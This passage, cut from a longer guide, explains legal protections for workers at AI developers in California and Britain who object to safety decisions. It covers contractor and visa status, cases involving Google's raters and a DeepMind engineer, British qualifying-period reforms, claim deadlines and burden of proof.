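| New employee | Yes, unless a supervisor or manager | Only if responsible for critical safety risks | Yes | Yes, from the first day | Yes |
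| Independent contractor | No | No | Only if legally an employee | Sometimes | Yes |
| Staff of an outsourcing firm | Yes | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Paid intern or employed fellow | Yes | Only if responsible for critical safety risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unpaid intern | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, unless a university provides the placement | Yes |
| Employee on a work visa | As for colleagues | As for colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

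**Independent contractors** may legally be employees even if their contract calls them contractors. California treats a worker as an employee under its Labor Code unless the hiring company proves that it does not control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business doing that kind of work. Some professions are exempt from this test. A developer would struggle to prove that rating its models is outside its usual business. The NLRB uses a different test, so the same freelancer could be an employee under section 1102.5 and a contractor under section 7. A genuine contractor cannot bring a *Tameny* claim.

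Britain protects contractors who count as "workers", but the government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* says that other self-employed people are unlikely to qualify. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, points out that European law covers the self-employed and volunteers as well.

**Interns and fellows** should find out who employs them. Anthropic has advertised fellowships with an outside firm as the employer. In a 2019 case involving Amnesty International, the NLRB held that unpaid interns were not employees. The end of a fixed term can also leave a gap in protection. In *Daly v. Exxon* (1997), a California appeal court held that an employee could not bring a *Tameny* claim over her employer's refusal to renew her contract, though she could sue under a statute protecting workplace safety complaints. In Britain, non-renewal counts as a dismissal.

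**Visa holders** have much the same rights as their colleagues but less time to use them. Someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. Britain also usually allows 60 days after the Home Office cuts the visa short. An NLRB case can take years, so the temporary court order available under SB 53 could help a visa holder more than a citizen, but only if the visa holder is a covered employee. California also forbids employers from threatening to report someone's immigration status in retaliation for using employment rights.

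### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, employs people who rate the answers of Google's AI models. Some of them had begun working with the Alphabet Workers Union by early 2024, and membership grew after a survey revealed complaints about pay and conditions, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Other raters worked for staffing agencies that supplied them to GlobalLogic. The Nation (2025) reported that the agencies' cut left them with about two thirds of their colleagues' wages.

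In February 2025 the union filed a charge with the NLRB, alleging that GlobalLogic had restricted discussion of pay and dismissed a worker for starting conversations about it. Fortune (2025) put the number of raters at around 1,800. Hundreds lost their jobs in the first months of the year, and by May about 1,400 were left.

Workers also said GlobalLogic banned them from using internal social channels, one of the few ways they could meet while working remotely. Ricardo Levario, a former teacher, kept using the channels and lost his job. He says he lost it days after filing a whistleblower complaint. Two other workers took their dismissals to the NLRB. In August, GlobalLogic and its subcontractors laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI, according to WIRED.

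This doesn't prove that the layoffs were retaliation, since GlobalLogic may have needed fewer raters. No NLRB ruling on the charges appears to be public. But section 7 clearly protects discussion of pay, and these workers still lost their jobs long before any ruling. A rater who objected to a safety policy could also lose their job long before a ruling, and would have a weaker legal claim.

### When the client counts as an employer

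Google told WIRED that the raters worked for GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, which were responsible for their employment conditions. Under the NLRB's 2020 joint-employer rule, a client shares that responsibility only if it has substantial direct and immediate control over matters such as pay, hours, hiring, discipline or supervision. A developer that assigns each rater's tasks and decides whom to remove is more likely to count as a joint employer than one that buys finished ratings.

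Even a favourable ruling can come too late to help contract workers. Staff in Texas who worked on YouTube Music through the outsourcing firm Cognizant voted for a union in 2023, and the NLRB ordered Google and Cognizant to bargain with it. The workers lost their jobs in early 2024 as the contract ended. Fortune (2024) reported that their union accused both companies of retaliation. In January 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the bargaining order as moot, because the contract had expired and the companies no longer had a team to bargain over.

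The staff supplied by Accenture had a similar wait. In August 2023 the Alphabet Workers Union asked the NLRB to treat Google's parent company as a joint employer of these staff. By then, more than 70% of the 118 people in the proposed bargaining unit had learned that they would lose their jobs, according to Fortune (2023). The NLRB ruled against Google over the Accenture staff in April 2026.

A worker can still claim lost pay after a contract ends, but only from an employer that broke the law. In *Malbaff Landscape Construction* (1968), the NLRB held that a company may stop doing business with a supplier because of union activity among the supplier's staff. In *Dews Construction* (1977), it held that a company may not order a supplier to dismiss particular workers for such activity. The model rater therefore has a better case if the developer asks the staffing firm to remove her by name than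 if it cancels the whole contract. She should keep any message that shows who made the decision.

A California appeal court held in *McVeigh v. Recology* (2013) that section 1102.5 also covers reports of unlawful acts by third parties. So the staffing firm could not lawfully punish her for telling the Attorney General that the developer had violated SB 53, even though SB 53's own whistleblower protections exclude her.

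British whistleblowing law makes it easier to hold a client responsible. Under that law, an agency worker's employer includes anyone who substantially determines the terms of her work. In *Day v Health Education England* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that both the body that placed a junior doctor and the hospital where he worked could meet this test.

### Britain's qualifying period

The service needed for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim will fall from two years to six months on 1 January 2027, according to the government's *Factsheet* on the Employment Rights Act 2025. The government has made the regulations to bring the change into force, and Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Unfair Dismissal Reform* (2026) confirmed the date on 1 December. Anyone with six months' service when the change takes effect will gain protection immediately.

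The scientist, with one year's service, cannot claim unfair dismissal if his job ends on 31 December 2026 but can if it ends a day later. The official guide *Unfair dismissal rights* bases the test on the date employment ends. Someone dismissed in December should not expect to qualify by waiting until the new year to file, although Greenberg Traurig's *UK Employment Law Reforms* (2026) refers to claims made from 1 January. The firm also notes that the statutory notice period can sometimes count towards service, which could help an employee dismissed just before reaching six months. An employer cannot delay the right by extending probation.

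Once he qualifies, his employer will need a fair reason to dismiss him, such as misconduct or redundancy, and will have to act reasonably. It would struggle to justify dismissing him for a polite memo about the deleted commitment, but would have a stronger defence if he had ignored repeated instructions about how to protest.

The reform also removes the limit on compensation for lost earnings, now £123,543 or a year's pay, whichever is lower. That could matter to a highly paid researcher who cannot find similar work, but the median award in 2023/24 was only £6,746.

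### British claims that need no qualifying service

An employee dismissed mainly for taking part in union activities can, like a whistleblower, claim unfair dismissal from the first day of employment. The two-year rule also does not apply if the main reason for the dismissal relates to the employee's political opinions. In that case he would still have to show that the dismissal was unfair, and no well-known ruling decides whether views about AI safety count as political.

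Discrimination law also protects certain philosophical beliefs from the first day of work. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change and the duty to act on it could qualify. A protected belief must be genuine, serious and coherent, concern a weighty aspect of human life, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. It must also be more than an opinion based on the information currently available.

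A conviction that nobody should build machines that humans cannot control might pass this test, but the view that a company set one of its danger thresholds too high looks more like an opinion about current evidence. An employer may respond to the way someone expresses a protected belief if the response is proportionate. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal ruled for a school employee whose dismissal over Facebook posts had been disproportionate. Agency workers can bring a discrimination claim against the client as well as the agency.

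### The DeepMind engineer's claim

A pending case against Google combines several of these arguments. A research engineer of Palestinian heritage at Google DeepMind in London handed out flyers accusing the company of supplying "military AI" to forces "committing genocide". NDTV's *AI Engineer Says Google Fired Him After Protest Over Israel Deals* reports that he also emailed colleagues to criticise Google for deleting its pledge on weapons and surveillance. According to *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) by Foxglove, a campaign group that supports his case, several hundred colleagues signed a petition he helped organise to restore the pledge.

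Human resources staff then met him and, according to Foxglove, gave him the strong impression that the company discouraged any criticism of the changed principles. He kept distributing flyers and posters, and his employment ended in September or October 2025 (accounts differ). He says Google dismissed him, while Google concluded that he had resigned.

He has brought claims for unfair dismissal, retaliation for whistleblowing, and discrimination based on his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. Google told Computer Weekly that his account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that it would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions or debating constructively within its policies (*Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*). No tribunal ruling has been reported as of early December 2026.

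The whistleblowing claim rests on his argument that Google was breaching a legal duty to prevent genocide. Google could reply that international law places this duty on governments, but he may need to show only that he reasonably believed Google had broken a legal obligation. His belief discrimination claim does not depend on whether Google had such a duty. The tribunal may still have to decide whether he resigned, whether his belief qualifies for legal protection, and whether Google acted because of the belief or because of how he protested.

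This is the closest known case to the scientist's, because the engineer also wanted the company to restore a deleted commitment. But his reported claims rely on the war in Gaza and international law, not on any right to have the old AI Principles restored. A ruling in his favor would not necessarily help someone whose only complaint is that the company weakened a danger threshold.

### Steps after a dismissal

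Anyone dismissed after objecting should write down what happened while she remembers it, including who knew about her objection and when. She can keep her own contract, pay records and dismissal letter, but should not forward company files to a personal account or delete anything from a work device. In California she can request her personnel file, which the employer must normally provide within 30 days. In Britain she can ask for the personal data the company holds about her, which it must usually provide within a month. She should keep a record of her search for a new job, because a court or tribunal can reduce compensation if she made no reasonable effort to find one.

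She should see a lawyer before signing an exit agreement, and check these deadlines first:

| Claim | Usual deadline |
|---|---|
| Interim relief for a whistleblowing dismissal in Britain | 7 days after the job ends |
| Sarbanes-Oxley complaint to the US Labor Department | 180 days |
| NLRB charge | 6 months |
| Most British tribunal claims | 6 months, or 3 months for events before 1 October 2026 |
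| Retaliation complaint to California's Labor Commissioner | 1 year |
| *Tameny* lawsuit | 2 years |
| Lawsuit for damages under section 1102.5 | 3 years |

Interim relief usually keeps an employee's pay going until the tribunal decides the case (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime*, 2026). The employee must show that the claim has a good chance of success, which is hard to do within a week. The scientist should therefore have his evidence in order before making a disclosure. For most other British claims, an employee must first contact the conciliation service Acas, and doing so normally pauses the deadline.

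The British government is consulting on whether to set a 14-day limit for interim relief, protect some self-employed people and list AI risks more clearly in the law, according to The National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status*. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, and none of these proposals is law yet.

### Who has to prove the reason

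Retaliation cases often depend on who must prove the real reason for the dismissal. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint salesman said his supervisor had told him to spoil slow-selling paint by mixing the wrong colours, so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline and later lost his job. PPG said it dismissed him for poor sales. A federal judge ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that this explanation was false.

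The California Supreme Court ruled that an employee suing under section 1102.5 does not have to disprove the employer's explanation for dismissing her. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, the employer has to meet the same demanding standard of proof as under SB 53. California also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, though the employer can rebut that presumption.

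Britain's rules are less favourable to new staff. Protect quotes an official review that found workers may struggle to prove they lost their jobs because of a disclosure. *Google wins tribunal case as whistleblower retaliation claim is dismissed* (HR Katha, March 2026) reports that Victoria Woodall, a senior Google employee in London, was made redundant after reporting a manager's behaviour, and that a tribunal found no connection between the two.

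Once an employee has completed the qualifying period, the employer must show its reason for the dismissal. The January reform will therefore also help the scientist if he claims the company dismissed him for whistleblowing. In a discrimination case, the burden of proof moves to the employer once there are facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination.

### The three objectors compared

| | Engineer in San Francisco | Scientist in London | Model rater in California |
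|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal without a good reason | Lawful | Ordinary unfair dismissal claim only if his job ends on or after 1 January 2027 | Lawful, and the developer can end her assignment |
| Objecting alone to the deletion | Usually unprotected | Usually unprotected before January, unless a protected belief is involved | Usually unprotected |
| Joint letter about effects on staff | Section 7 probably applies | Protected if it is a union activity | Section 7 probably applies, mainly against the staffing firm |
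| Reporting the week of training without safeguards | Protected if she reasonably believes it broke the law; SB 53 may also cover a catastrophic danger | Protected if he reasonably believes it broke a legal duty or endangered people, and that reporting it is in the public interest | Protected against the staffing firm if she reasonably believes it broke the law |
| Main difficulty in court | Finding a law that the company broke | Proving the reason for dismissal, especially before January | Holding the developer responsible |
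| First deadline to check | 180 days for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, if it applies; otherwise 6 months for an NLRB charge | 7 days for interim relief | 6 months for an NLRB charge |
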